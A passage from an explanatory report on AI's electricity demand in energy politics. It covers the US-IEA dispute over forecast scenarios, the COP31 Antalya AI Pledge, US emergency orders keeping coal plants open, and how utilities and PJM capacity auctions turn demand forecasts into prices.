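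European ministers disagreed with Wright in different tones. Austria's Elisabeth Zehetner said Europe would not let itself be "blackmailed". Sophie Hermans, the Dutch deputy prime minister, who chaired the meeting, defended the Net Zero scenario, saying governments need to see the consequences of the choices they make or avoid. France was more conciliatory. President Emmanuel Macron called for an orderly transition away from fossil fuels, while his finance minister, Roland Lescure, played down the threat and said he looked forward to working with Wright on nuclear energy. Lescure also welcomed American gas for French industry, though he said the long-term goal was to end Europe's dependence on imported fossil fuels, according to *US To West's Energy Watchdog* (2026), a Reuters story reprinted by IENE.

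Wright claimed that many countries agreed with him in private. He named none of them, so nobody can check.

The United States contributes less money to the IEA than the threat might suggest. Reuters put US dues at about $6 million a year out of a budget of $22 million, which would be 27%, but Carbon Brief and The Irish Times give the US share as 14%. If the $6 million and the 14% are both right, the whole budget is about $43 million, and Reuters may have left out voluntary contributions. At the meeting, Ed Miliband, the British energy secretary, pledged another £12 million ($16 million) to the IEA's Clean Energy Transitions Programme, more than twice the yearly US dues. Money for that program cannot simply replace dues, but the pledge suggests that the other members could cover the loss if they wanted to. They would find it harder to replace the world's largest oil producer and consumer in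 the emergency system that the IEA was created to run.

### AI as common ground

For the first time since 2017, the ministers did not issue a joint communiqué. Hermans published a chair's summary instead, which does not need every government's agreement. Its wording shows roughly how much support each point had.

In the summary published by the IEA (2026), "a large majority of Ministers" stress the energy transition and the path to net zero, and "many Ministers" note the renewed interest in nuclear power. The two paragraphs on AI refer to "Ministers" without a qualifier. These ministers recognize AI as a transformative technology for energy systems, welcome the observatory, and ask the IEA to keep producing data on AI and to explore a permanent forum for governments and industry. AI is one of the summary's eight headings, whereas the section on electricity security in the 2024 communiqué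 did not mention it.

The ministers could agree on AI partly because they left open which fuel should power it. The summary calls for meeting data center demand "in a sustainable approach", including by building power plants and grids faster. Miliband could read that as support for wind farms and Wright as support for gas plants. Ireland's energy minister, Darragh O'Brien, chaired a session with industry on energy and AI, according to the Government of Ireland's *Minister O'Brien attends 2026 International Energy Agency Ministerial* (2026). Ireland has more experience of the problem than most countries because data centers already use a large share of its electricity.

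The IEA's own figures support either reading, because the agency expected renewables to meet more of the growth in data center demand than gas would worldwide, but less than gas would in the United States.

### How much of the American case was about AI?

Wright's forceful argument about AI has mainly concerned American power plants. In September 2025 he called AI "Manhattan Project 2", after the wartime program that built the atomic bomb, and said the United States would become a secondary power if China got well ahead. In *A Conversation With U.S. Secretary of Energy Chris Wright* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2025), he described plans to close 100 GW of mostly coal and gas plants within five years and build only 22 GW of firm capacity. He said the country instead needed at least 100 GW more. He was already using emergency powers to keep coal plants open.

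He did not mention the IEA in that conversation or credit the 100 GW to it. The agency would have been an odd source for him, because Berkeley Lab, part of his own department, forecasts much faster growth in US data centers.

The excerpts of Wright's Paris speech in Creitz (2026), *'Zero percent chance'*, cover electricity prices, factories leaving Europe, and people who lack clean cooking fuel, but do not mention AI. He said that the world had spent $10 trillion on wind, solar and batteries, which supplied about 2.6% of its energy, and that electricity prices were 50% higher in US states with renewable energy mandates than in other states. Ifri's *Replay*, a summary of his talk at a French foreign policy institute during the same visit, covers gas exports, nuclear power, grids and the possible withdrawal from the IEA, and also does not mention AI.

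Wright did not connect the two arguments in his published remarks in Paris. An official could connect them by saying that AI needs a lot of gas, and that projections of falling gas demand are dangerous because they discourage the investment AI depends on. The IEA's data would give this argument little support, because its Stated Policies Scenario already had gas demand growing until 2035 and data centers account for only a small part of world gas use.

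At the ministerial in Paris, Miliband relied on rising demand more directly than Wright did. He said the "age of electricity is unstoppable" and that clean energy was the most secure and affordable way for many countries to meet the growth. He was talking about all electricity, of which AI is a small share. He and Wright agreed that demand was growing, but neither based his argument on a particular forecast for data centers.

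### Did the agency give in?

Critics on both sides think that Trump's administration changed the IEA. Climate Analytics (2025), a climate research institute, called the Current Policies Scenario a "zombie scenario" that Trump had pressed the agency to resurrect. Stephan Singer of CAN International, a network of environmental groups, said the IEA was "backsliding". An opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *The International Energy Agency gets realistic*, credited Wright with the change. Wright implied the same when he praised Birol for restoring the scenario and said the agency had taken its first steps toward reform. NCEA's *The Return of Realism in Global Oil Forecasts* also welcomed the scenario as a more realistic baseline. NCEA is an American think tank whose executive director, Mark Mills, wrote the failed 1999 forecast about coal and computers.

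The timing supports the claim that the IEA acted under pressure. It had left the scenario out for five years and restored it four months after the United States threatened to leave. It also placed the scenario ahead of the others in the chapters and data tables, and mentioned Net Zero less often. The agency says it consulted all its members, but that does not rule out pressure, since the United States is one of them.

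Restoring the scenario did not remove the finding Wright had attacked. In the 2025 outlook, coal and oil demand still peaked by about 2030 under Stated Policies. But the peak in gas moved from before 2030 to 2035, and expected coal use in 2030 rose by about 6%. Some of that change is legitimate, because the projections should change when a government changes its laws, as the United States did by repealing its climate policies.

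The revived scenario was also less favorable to fossil fuels than the old one. It projected carbon dioxide emissions of about 38 billion tonnes in 2050, 10 billion less than the IEA projected when it last modeled the scenario in 2019. Even under the narrowest reading of government policy, projected emissions had fallen by about a fifth.

The ministers' language changed more. In their 2024 communiqué (IEA, 2024), ministers told the agency to keep climate change and sustainable development "at the centre of its activities and analysis", along with energy security. Net zero appears more than a dozen times in that communiqué and once in the 2026 summary, in a paragraph under energy security. *US succeeds in erasing climate from global energy body's priorities* (Giordano, 2026) and *A quiet climate retreat at IEA* (Storrow and Schonhardt, 2026) both attribute the change to American pressure.

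They are right about the cause, but governments wrote those texts, not Birol's staff. Because a communiqué needs consensus, the United States could block a joint statement about climate change without persuading anyone. The same summary records strong interest in the agency's continued tracking of the energy transition. At the meeting, members also unanimously invited Colombia to become the 33rd member, according to the IEA's account, which omits the dispute. The IEA's *Shared Goals* (2024), which every new member must endorse, still include helping with the transition to net zero by 2050.

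The IEA's AI program does not look like a concession to Trump. The agency started it while Joe Biden was still president, and the program's figures do not especially help the American case. The program became more useful to the agency once climate change was so divisive, because AI was a popular subject that no member opposed.

Birol replied that the IEA is "data-driven" and "nonpolitical", and that examining the data led it to change its scenarios. This is a fair defense of the numbers but a weaker explanation for the choice of scenarios, because data cannot determine which hypothetical futures should get a chapter. Most likely, Washington sped up the return of the Current Policies Scenario and secured it a prominent place, at a time when diverging government policies had given the IEA a respectable reason to include it.

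### The 2026 outlook and the deadline

At the end of the February meeting, Birol promised only that the IEA would "continue to have multiple scenarios". Asked whether Net Zero would be one of them, he said the agency had not yet thought about the next outlook.

The IEA's outlook of November 2026 kept the same three main scenarios as the year before, and their results changed little despite the Hormuz crisis, according to Carbon Brief's *'Largest energy shock in history' is 'turbocharging' electrification* (2026). Current Policies includes only measures already in law or in force. Stated Policies adds firmly developed plans, but doesn't assume that governments will meet every pledge. Net Zero starts from the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C in 2100 and works backward. In that scenario, the IEA now finds, temperatures would first reach 1.7°C and stay above 1.5°C for decades.

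Both camps can cite the new edition. The IEA said that carbon dioxide emissions might have peaked in 2025, and it added a case in which governments respond to the Hormuz crisis by cutting oil and gas use faster. But Beer (2026) points out in *IEA Sees Permanent Change in Energy Use, Mixed Prospects for Fossil Fuels* that fossil fuel demand falls only gradually in four of the outlook's five possible futures.

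The year Wright gave the agency ends in February 2027, before the next outlook is due in the autumn, so the agency will not have dropped the scenario he objected to by then. He could wait longer, since his wording was "in the next year or so". Birol's term also ends in 2027. Wright said in February 2026 that the United States was "undecided or neutral" about who should lead the agency. If it left, it would lose its say in the choice.

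## What have the UN climate talks done about AI's power use?

The UN climate talks have not limited how much electricity data centers use or set rules for the power plants that supply them. Governments, companies and UN agencies have written voluntary texts instead. The most detailed is the Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge, which the Turkish hosts of COP31 launched in November 2026. Only nine of its 90 endorsements at launch came from countries, and none of the big American technology companies joined.

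Binding climate law covers AI only indirectly. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments must submit climate plans and report national emissions. Emissions from a gas plant that supplies a data center count toward the national total, like those from any other power plant. But each government picks its own targets, and none has to set one for data centers. The United States, whose data centers use the most electricity, has withdrawn from the process altogether.

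### The texts before Antalya

In COP31's *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge*, the signatories list the earlier agreements they are building on. The main ones differ in who agreed to them and in whether they deal with AI's own footprint:

| Text | Who agreed to it | Subject | What it binds anyone to do about data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| COP28 decisions on technology, 2023 | All parties, by consensus | A UN initiative on using AI for climate action | Nothing |
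| COP29 Declaration on Green Digital Action, 2024 | Governments and organizations that chose to endorse it | Cutting the digital industry's emissions and using digital tools for climate action | Nothing |
| COP30's Belém Technology Implementation Programme, 2025 | Parties to the Paris Agreement, by consensus | Support for the technologies developing countries need | Nothing |
| UN Environment Assembly resolution UNEP/EA.7/Res.9, December 2025 | UN member countries | Environmental sustainability of AI systems | Nothing; the Assembly can only make recommendations to governments |

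The COP28 and COP30 decisions have the most formal standing, since every party had to accept them. They treat AI and other technologies as tools that poorer countries should be able to use. The two texts on the environmental impact of computing have less force. Azerbaijan launched the COP29 declaration outside the negotiations, at a day of digital technology events, and Türkiye later used the same format for its pledge. The Environment Assembly, which oversees the UN Environment Programme, can assign work to that agency's staff but cannot regulate companies or power plants.

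António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has asked for more than any of these texts contain. In July 2025 he called on every major technology company to run all its data centers on renewable energy by 2030. Data centers would need roughly 820 TWh more renewable electricity a year than they use now, or about a sixth of the growth in renewable output that the IEA expects by then. That much is attainable, but it would leave less of the new supply for other users, and some of it would be generated at hours that don't match data centers' demand. Guterres has no power to enforce the request. At the opening of COP31 he criticized the fossil fuel industry instead, saying, "The dinosaurs did not have a lobby, but fossil fuels do" (quoted in Beyond Fossil Fuels' *COP31*, 2026).

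Governments also touched on the subject at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. The joint statement made sustainable AI a priority and welcomed the IEA's plan to monitor AI's energy use, but it set no target, and the United States and Britain did not sign it.

### Türkiye's case for the pledge

Turkish officials decided well before COP31 to make AI a prominent topic there. In September they said, "We must openly discuss AI's growing energy consumption", according to CNA's *COP31 host says AI climate footprint to be a summit priority* (2026). They published the pledge in late October and launched it on November 16 with the ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications.

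In the announcement from ITU (2026), Murat Kurum, the Turkish president of COP31, said that the rapid growth of AI should be "powered and deployed responsibly" and should benefit climate action. He did not ask countries to build fewer data centers. His team launched the pledge alongside an initiative on AI for clean technology and a compact on green industry, according to Hindustan Times' *COP31 pushes industrial electrification, responsible AI as climate priorities* (2026). The presidency therefore presented AI as part of industrial development, with environmental harm that good management could reduce.

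The pledge's preamble says that electricity use by AI-focused data centers rose by 50% in 2025. The figure is accurate but one of the most dramatic available, since use by all data centers rose by only 17%. At the launch, the ITU's deputy head, Tomas Lamanauskas, said that the electricity use of data centers powering AI would double by 2030, allAfrica (2026) reports. That is the IEA's projection for all data centers, and it expects use by AI-focused ones to triple.

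### Clean power and grid costs

Signatories commit to four broad aims: powering and building AI infrastructure sustainably, managing AI systems responsibly from design to disposal, supporting the assessment and reporting of environmental effects, and strengthening support for using AI in climate action. The words "for example by" introduce the specific measures under each aim, so a government could ignore a particular measure and still say it was pursuing the aim. The preamble also states that the objectives "create no new obligations".

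The pledge's most important measure is to increase the share of AI and data center infrastructure that runs on "zero- and low-emission energy". It gives no starting share, target or deadline, and it doesn't define low-emission energy. Diplomats often use similar language to keep several technologies acceptable. At COP28, governments listed renewables, nuclear power and carbon capture as examples of zero- and low-emission technologies, and the same phrase appears in UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft from the Antalya negotiations. A country could therefore reasonably count a gas plant that captures its carbon dioxide, though an ordinary gas plant would be much harder to defend.

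A rising share of clean power can also hide rising emissions. By the IEA's 2025 estimates, renewables and nuclear power supplied about 42% of data centers' electricity, and the agency expected them to supply about half in 2030. Applying those shares to the latest consumption figures gives this result:

1. In 2025, data centers used 485 TWh, of which about 280 TWh came from other sources, almost entirely coal and gas.
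2. In 2030, they would use 950 TWh, of which about 475 TWh would come from coal and gas.
3. The clean share would have grown, while fossil generation for data centers would have risen by roughly 70%.

The world as a whole would thus meet this part of the pledge if the IEA's forecast held. To keep fossil generation at its 2025 level, the clean share would have to reach about 70%. A limit on emissions, or on the fossil electricity that data centers use, would have avoided this problem, but fast-growing countries and companies would have found it much harder to accept.

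The sentence on grid costs is even more open to interpretation. Signatories may help make AI sustainable by "appropriately allocating infrastructure costs", including the cost of transmission upgrades. A consumer group could read that as a promise to charge data centers for the lines they need. A developer could argue that everyone benefits from a stronger grid, so all customers should share the cost. The pledge includes no principle for choosing between these readings, but it does put the need to decide who pays into a UN-backed text.

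### Reporting and the optional commitments

Governments that endorse the pledge can choose further commitments from a list called Annex A. These use stronger verbs than the main text. The World Resources Institute (WRI), a research organization in Washington, proposed firmer measures still in WRI's *Antalya AI Pledge Must Turn Climate Ambition into Accountability* (2026). The table sets the three side by side:

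| | Main text | Annex A | WRI's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity supply | Increase the share of zero- and low-emission energy | Progressively require AI operations to use it | Power data centers with clean energy |
| Disclosure | Cooperate on assessment methods and help to share results | Progressively request energy and environmental data from AI providers; begin publishing a national inventory of digital technology's energy use and emissions | Make companies disclose their energy and water use in full |
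| Grid upgrades | Allocate costs "appropriately" | No option under the headings for measurement and infrastructure | Make companies pay for their own |
| Local communities | No commitment | No option under the headings for measurement and infrastructure | Involve them in decisions from the start |

The introduction to Annex A describes the choices as an indication of "interest and priorities", which governments will work into their laws and policies as they see fit. A signatory could therefore select the clean power option, which seems to promise regulation, and take years to draft a rule without breaking its word.

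The disclosure options could do more good than the clean power option, even though governments would only be requesting data. If companies reported the total electricity their AI systems use, forecasters could replace much of their guesswork with measurements. The ITU published guidelines in 2026 for assessing an AI system's environmental impact, so governments can all request the data in the same form.

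The ITU has made the follow-up sound stricter than the pledge's text does. Its announcement described "measurable actions" and yearly tracking through 2030, and Lamanauskas said the agency would hold participants accountable. The text invites signatories to "take stock of collective progress" at each COP, beginning with COP32 in 2027, and to "showcase" what they have done. A collective review could report that signatories' combined clean share had risen without naming any whose share had fallen. Nothing in the text prevents the ITU from publishing results by signatory, but the ITU can't compel anyone to supply them.

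WRI supported the pledge's direction and its attention to finance for developing countries. It objected that the text had no mechanism to hold countries and companies to their promises and no safeguards on water and air quality. The pledge does mention water efficiency, but an efficient data center can still strain a dry town's water supply. Evan Tachovsky, WRI's chief data and AI officer, suggested that leading countries and companies could adopt the stronger measures themselves and use the review at COP32 to press for accountability.

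### Who signed

By the morning of the launch, 80 endorsers had made 271 commitments. The number of endorsers reached 90 that day, according to *COP31 AI pledge draws little support from US tech giants* (2026). Nine were countries, and the rest were companies, research groups and other organizations. South Korea was the only large user of AI among the countries, since the other eight were small. Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer and cloud computing provider, was the only big technology company.

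These signatories have little control over AI's electricity demand. The United States and China use about 70% of the electricity consumed by data centers, and the IEA expects them to account for nearly 80% of the growth to 2030, as allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) notes. Neither government had signed at the launch. Alibaba's endorsement brings in some Chinese data centers, but it doesn't commit China to regulating the others.

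Meta, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia did not respond to questions about the pledge. Amazon declined to comment on it and pointed to its own climate target. The companies may have stayed out because joining would have tied them to a UN process that President Trump has abandoned, or because it would have subjected them to a yearly public review when some shareholders and many communities already object to new data centers. The pledge demands so little that cost was probably not the reason. Companies may still sign, as the ITU is still approaching them and will accept signatures until COP32.

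The absence of the United States matters more than the number of missing companies, because the US government is best placed to regulate the country's more than 400 hyperscale data centers. It sent no delegation to Antalya, the second year in a row it has missed the talks. According to a report released on the day of the launch, those data centers emit roughly as much carbon dioxide as Denmark. Denmark produces only about 0.1% of the world's emissions, so the comparison gives more reason for concern about growth than for alarm about the present total.

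### Was AI part of the formal negotiations?

Governments do not appear to have bargained over AI's electricity use at COP31 in Antalya. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) covers the formal negotiations under eighteen headings, including finance, trade, gender and agriculture, and none is about AI. The parties also adopted seven decisions on technology. The most important one settled who would host the UN's Climate Technology Centre, according to Chatterjee and Kung (2026) in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*. AI may have come up in the technology discussions, but it was not among the issues that divided the conference.

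Those who publicly raised AI's electricity demand were mostly organizers, UN officials and campaigners. Kurum and Lamanauskas did so at the launch. Bruce Douglas, head of the industry group Global Renewables Alliance, told The Verge that "an AI boom cannot be allowed to become a fossil fuel boom". None of them was negotiating for a country, although Kurum presided over the conference.

The main dispute was over whether the closing agreement, the proposed Antalya Pact, should mention fossil fuels. Carbon Brief's *First draft cover decision lands at COP31* (2026) reports that negotiations on it began with 144 paragraphs of competing priorities. The final version referred to the COP28 agreement on moving away from fossil fuels but did not itself mention them. Darragh O'Brien, the Irish minister who had chaired the IEA's session on energy and AI in February, spoke for the European Union. He refused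 to accept a pact that "does not even mention fossil fuels" (quoted in Deng, *COP31 draft sidesteps fossil fuels as climate finance divides persist*, 2026). Britain and several countries vulnerable to climate change also rejected it, and the pact failed.

Chatterjee and Kung give the other side's account in a piece for the Third World Network, an advocacy group that usually supports developing countries' positions. Relying largely on unnamed sources, they report that negotiators from several developing-country groups warned they would block any pact that included voluntary initiatives. The negotiators were objecting to Brazil's roadmap for moving away from fossil fuels, but the same principle would have kept out the AI pledge. One negotiator told the presidency that it could issue its own declaration if it wanted to include matters without consensus.

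Türkiye had already taken that approach with its AI pledge, which survived the collapse of the pact because it didn't need every country's agreement. The pledge could also include more about data centers than Saudi Arabia, the EU and small island countries would probably have accepted in a joint decision. But countries could ignore it without having to block it.

### The electrification goal

Türkiye's main energy proposal at COP31 was to raise electricity's share of the world's final energy consumption from about 23% to 35% by 2035. Final energy is the energy that reaches users, in forms such as electricity, gasoline and gas. Supporters wanted people to replace gasoline cars with electric ones, and gas boilers with heat pumps. Carbon Brief counted around 80 countries behind the goal, while Beyond Fossil Fuels counted 90 by November 18, including all 27 EU members.

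The final draft of the pact kept the 35% goal and support for capturing carbon dioxide on a very large scale, according to *COP31* (Das, 2026), which described a late version. Because the pact failed, the goal did not become part of a decision adopted by all parties. It remains a voluntary target for the countries that back it. The EU supported the goal but rejected the pact, so the dispute over fossil fuels prevented the electrification goal from being formally adopted.

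Growth in data centers' electricity use would contribute very little to the target. If the 28,600 TWh of electricity used in 2025 was about 23% of final energy, the total was roughly 124,000 TWh. The IEA's Base Case adds 708 TWh to data centers' consumption by 2035. If nothing else changed, that would raise electricity's share by less than half of one percentage point, and the target requires 12.

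It also wouldn't reduce fossil fuel use in the way the goal's supporters intend. An electric car replaces one that burns gasoline, but a new AI server usually doesn't replace anything that burns fuel, so it cuts emissions only if the AI saves energy somewhere else. Data centers also compete with cars and heat pumps for grid connections, investment and clean power. Douglas asked whether "new green electrons" should go to air conditioning, electrification or data centers, and neither the pledge nor the electrification goal contains an answer.

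Beyond Fossil Fuels, a European campaign network, objected that the goal did not require the new electricity to come from renewables or to replace fossil fuels. More than 120 organizations had asked for such conditions. The omission made the goal easier for gas producers and countries with growing coal power to accept. It also means a country could count an AI campus with its own gas plant as progress toward 35%.

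### Calls for a moratorium

Some campaigners want to stop large data centers rather than improve them. Beyond Fossil Fuels' *Data centres and AI at COP31* (2026) describes protests planned across Europe for November 6 and 7, where local communities would demand an immediate moratorium on large data centers. They argue that power is already scarce and that countries need to reduce both energy use and emissions. If they are right, a pledge to power growth more cleanly is based on the false assumption that energy use can keep growing.

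The case for a moratorium is strongest where the grid is full. A pause around Dublin or Amsterdam would leave more capacity for homes and heat pumps, give planners time to decide which projects they want, and protect residents from paying for power lines that a speculative developer might never use.

The effect on world demand would be much smaller. Europe, Africa, Latin America and most of Asia together account for only about a fifth of the growth the IEA expects by 2030, or roughly 95 TWh a year. A European moratorium could prevent only part of that, and companies could move some of the blocked projects to countries with dirtier electricity. A European rule requiring new sites to bring additional clean power might therefore do more for the climate than a ban. It would do less for communities that object mainly to noise, water use or the loss of land.

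### Developing countries want more computing

Many developing countries complain instead that they have too few data centers, and they worry that rich countries will control AI and the services built on it. In the pledge's preamble, signatories recognize that these countries struggle to obtain computing capacity, data, money and skills. Under the pledge's fourth aim, signatories may provide "enhanced and equitable access" to computing and cheap finance, particularly for the poorest countries and small islands. Annex A includes an option to train people to develop and use sustainable AI.

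Supporters can point to uses of AI with clear public benefits. A team at the UN's university in Bonn used it to analyze 1,600 documents on disaster risk and identify where countries needed help. This work needs much less computing than training a leading model, so a government could support it without building a vast data center. Reliable access to computers elsewhere might be enough. But countries that want to keep sensitive data at home or build a technology industry have good reasons to want some data centers of their own.

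Africa could expand its computing greatly without much effect on world electricity demand. The IEA estimates that the continent's data centers used less than 1 kilowatt-hour per person in 2024 and will use just under 2 in 2030. Data centers in the United States used about 650 per person in 2025. At 10 kilowatt-hours per person, Africa's 1.5 billion people would have accounted for about 15 TWh in 2025, or 3% of what data centers used worldwide. On a world scale, slowing growth in the richest markets does not really conflict with allowing much more of it in the poorest.

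The conflict arises inside countries with weak grids. More than 560 million people in sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity, and many others have unreliable supply. A data center that takes existing capacity may leave less for hospitals, factories and households. One that pays for new power plants and lines could improve supply for its neighbors, because a large, steady customer makes a new plant easier to finance. In an article for Rwanda's New Times, which allAfrica republished, Heritier Bahizi therefore argues for clear rules on how much energy data centers use and where it comes from. Bahizi adds that buying certificates for renewable power does not mean anyone has built new renewable plants.

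Poorer countries also need money, and the pledge includes no specific amount. WRI called the pledge's support for AI in developing countries noteworthy "if backed with real funds". When the summit closed, African negotiators criticized the lack of progress on climate finance in general. According to the IEA, less than $2.5 billion a year goes toward extending electricity access in sub-Saharan Africa. The leading hyperscalers and newer cloud companies would spend that much in less than a day and a half at their planned rate of investment for 2026.

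## How do utilities and governments use the forecasts at home?

Forecasts of AI demand influence which power plants companies build, which old ones stay open and who pays for them. A regulated utility can profit from a high forecast even if the demand never appears. In the United States, officials have cited AI demand to justify keeping coal plants running, and the forecasts have raised the price of reserving power for future years. Many voters have responded by trying to keep data centers out of their towns.

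### How a utility earns money from a forecast

In much of the United States, a single company supplies all the electricity in an area, and a state regulator sets its prices using roughly this formula:

*Allowed revenue = operating costs + depreciation + interest + return on shareholders' investment*

The utility passes on the cost of fuel without a markup, so its profit comes mainly from the return on what it has built. In a hypothetical example, the utility builds a $1 billion gas plant and writes it off over 30 years. Shareholders provide half the money at an allowed return of 10%, and lenders provide the rest at 5%.

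1. In the first year, shareholders earn $50 million on their $500 million.
2. Lenders receive $25 million in interest.
3. Depreciation returns $33 million of the original investment.
4. Customers therefore pay about $108 million, before fuel, staff and taxes.

The shareholders' return shrinks as the plant depreciates, but it totals about $775 million over 30 years. Shareholders earn this return even if the expected data center never opens, provided the regulator lets the utility charge its other customers for the plant.

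The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson described this temptation to overbuild in 1962. It exists only when the allowed return is higher than what shareholders could earn elsewhere at similar risk. Regulators can also refuse to let a utility recover the cost of a plant it should have known was unnecessary. A high forecast helps the utility here too, as evidence that building the plant was reasonable at the time.

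Utilities reply that the law requires them to serve customers who ask for power, and that a shortage does more damage than a surplus. A spare plant costs money but may become useful as demand grows, while a utility that is short of power needs years to build a new plant. This is a good argument, but its strength depends on how likely a shortage is. At an illustrative price of $2,500 per kilowatt, $1 billion buys 0.4 GW. If a blackout costs customers $10,000 per megawatt-hour, also an illustrative figure, a shortage of 0.4 GW costs them $4 million an hour. The first-year cost of the idle plant then equals the damage from about 27 hours of shortage. American planners commonly aim to limit shortages to about one day in ten years. The spare plant is therefore a cheap way to guard against shortages if the forecast is right, but poor value if the forecast is far too high.

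### The emergency case for old power plants

President Trump declared a national energy emergency on his first day back in office (*Declaring a National Energy Emergency*, 2025). In April 2025 he signed a second order, *Strengthening the Reliability and Security of the United States Electric Grid*, which named AI data centers as one cause of an "unprecedented surge" in electricity demand. He told the Department of Energy to identify regions with too little spare capacity and to stop critical plants larger than 50 MW in those regions from leaving the grid, as far as the law allowed.

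In an analysis published that July, the Department of Energy (2025) warned that power outages could increase a hundredfold by 2030, from single digits to more than 800 hours a year, if 104 GW of firm plants closed and companies added only 22 GW of new ones. Chris Wright used rounded versions of both numbers when he called for more firm power that September.

The department's assumption of 50 GW of new data center demand is reasonable. If those sites ran at 80% of their peak on average, they would use about 350 TWh a year, which is between the IEA's and Berkeley Lab's forecasts of growth by 2030. GridLab, an American group that advises on grid planning, called the department's assumption about overall demand growth "very aggressive" but not necessarily unreasonable.

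GridLab's more serious objections were to the department's assumptions about supply. According to federal data, only 52 GW of plants would retire by 2030, half of the department's figure. The data also included 35 GW of new gas plants and 53 GW of batteries, but the department had assumed that nobody would complete any new project after 2026. In the department's model, outage risk rose more than 30-fold in several regions even if no plant retired. Keeping old plants open would therefore not have prevented the crisis the department described, because most of the predicted risk came from assuming that companies would stop building.

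The US Department of Energy has kept power plants open under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which lets it order them to run temporarily during an emergency. Jones Day's *DOE Orders on Availability of Coal-Fired Power Plants Challenged in Court* (2026) lists coal plants in Washington state, Indiana, Michigan and Colorado that have received such orders. The first was the J.H. Campbell plant in Michigan, which Consumers Energy had planned to close in May 2025. State regulators and the regional grid operator had approved replacements that they expected to be cleaner and cheaper.

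Michigan and others sued, and in September 2026 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for them in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy*. The judges held that the department may use section 202(c) only when a risk of substantial shortage calls for immediate federal action. States are responsible for long-term planning, and they decide which plants to build or close. Even an accurate forecast of data center demand in 2030 is therefore weak grounds for an emergency order.

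Two months later, the department issued a seventh order for the same plant (Walton, 2026, *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*). The company says it has spent more than $300 million keeping Campbell open. It had joined the lawsuit on the government's side to protect its right to recover those costs from customers. The Regulatory Review's *The Energy Department Is Trying to Rewrite the Federal Power Act* (2026) argues that households across the Midwest will have to pay even if courts overturn the orders.

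The government used AI demand most directly as a justification in Florida. In June 2026 the Department of Energy ordered a 465 MW coal unit near Orlando to stay available, partly to serve potential data centers. Howland (2026), in *DOE orders OUC's 465-MW coal unit in Florida to continue running*, notes that Florida was at only "normal risk" of long-term shortages. When the department issued a new order in November, its announcement, *Energy Secretary Prevents Shutdown of Coal-Fired Power Generation in Florida* (Department of Energy, 2026), cited winter storms and did not mention data centers. The department also cited winter weather to justify the latest Campbell order. After the court's ruling, storms are a safer legal argument than unbuilt data centers.

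The Florida unit helped in cold weather, generating 66,230 MWh in the week from January 31, 2026, or about 85% of what it could have produced at full power. But its owner did not plan to shut it down until June, so it would have been available that winter even without an order to cancel the shutdown.

| Measure | Part played by AI demand | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| National energy emergency, January 2025 | One of many energy needs | Renewed in January 2026; ends in January 2027 unless Trump renews it again |
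| Grid reliability order, April 2025 | Named as a cause of rising demand | In force, though the court has narrowed the emergency power behind it |
| Campbell coal plant, Michigan | Winter storms cited in the latest announcement | Court overturned an earlier order; the seventh runs to February 12, 2027 |
| Stanton coal unit, Florida | Potential data centers cited in June, winter storms in November | Current order runs to February 28, 2027 |

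The department issued further orders in August to keep Indiana coal plants operating (Department of Energy, *Trump Administration Moves to Keep Indiana Coal Plants Operating*, 2026) and in November to keep mid-Atlantic generation available (Department of Energy, *Energy Secretary Keeps Critical Generation Available in Mid-Atlantic*, 2026).

Many more plants have stayed open than the orders cover. According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Keeps Critical, Coal-Fired Generation Operational Ahead of Winter* (2026), the administration saved more than 17 GW of coal capacity from closing in 2025. Coal units under emergency orders that year totaled well under 5 GW, so most of the 17 GW must come from plants whose owners postponed closure themselves. Higher expected demand gave them a commercial reason to wait, and looser environmental rules made waiting cheaper.

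### New gas plants and faster connections

Utilities also cite the forecasts when they ask regulators to approve new power plants. In December 2025, Georgia's regulator approved about 10 GW of new power plants and batteries for Georgia Power, which had attributed most of the expected growth in demand to data centers. Such approvals affect customers for longer than an emergency order does, because customers can keep paying for a gas plant for 30 years or more.

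Grid operators have created faster reviews of connection requests for new plants that can supply power at any hour. PJM Interconnection, which serves the mid-Atlantic and part of the Midwest, and its neighbors MISO and SPP won federal approval for theirs in 2025. GridLab expected the three programs to add about 43 GW by 2030. The programs shorten the wait for permission to connect but not the wait for turbines, so a project that hasn't already ordered turbines will struggle to be ready by 2030. Wind and solar developers complain that gas plants can now overtake projects that have waited for years.

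### How a forecast raises prices at auction

PJM operates the grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C., including the data center cluster in Northern Virginia. Most power plants there do not earn a regulated return. Their owners sell electricity and also sell capacity, which is a promise to be available when the grid needs it. PJM buys that promise in advance through an auction:

1. PJM forecasts the highest demand in a future year, including data centers that utilities expect.
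2. It adds a reserve for breakdowns and extreme weather.
3. Plant owners offer capacity, and PJM accepts the cheapest offers until it has enough.
4. Every accepted plant receives the price of the most expensive accepted offer.

Because of the last step, a small increase in forecast demand can raise the payment to every plant. Golden and colleagues cite an increase in the payment from $30 to $270 per megawatt per day between 2023 and 2024. In July 2026, PJM secured 138,318 MW for the year starting in June 2028 (PJM, 2026). That much capacity would cost about $1.5 billion a year at the lower price and $13.6 billion at the higher one. Owners of existing plants receive the higher price without building anything, so they also benefit from a high forecast.

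Howland (2026) reports in *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows* that PJM's July capacity auction reached the maximum price allowed, yet the shortfall in reserves grew. Crosier and colleagues report that forecast demand had risen by about 2 GW, while the auction attracted only about 525 MW of new supply. Julia Hoos of the consultancy Aurora Energy told Howland that the system "doesn't work to bring online new capacity".

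Crosier and colleagues offer a reason why high prices alone may not fix the shortage. A new plant takes years to build, and the investor can't get the money back if the data centers fail to appear. Each new plant also lowers the price that the investor's other plants earn. In their simplified model, an investor may rationally stop building while demand is still growing. In their simulation of Texas, wholesale prices would double in ten years, from $30 to $60 per megawatt-hour, if nobody added any supply.

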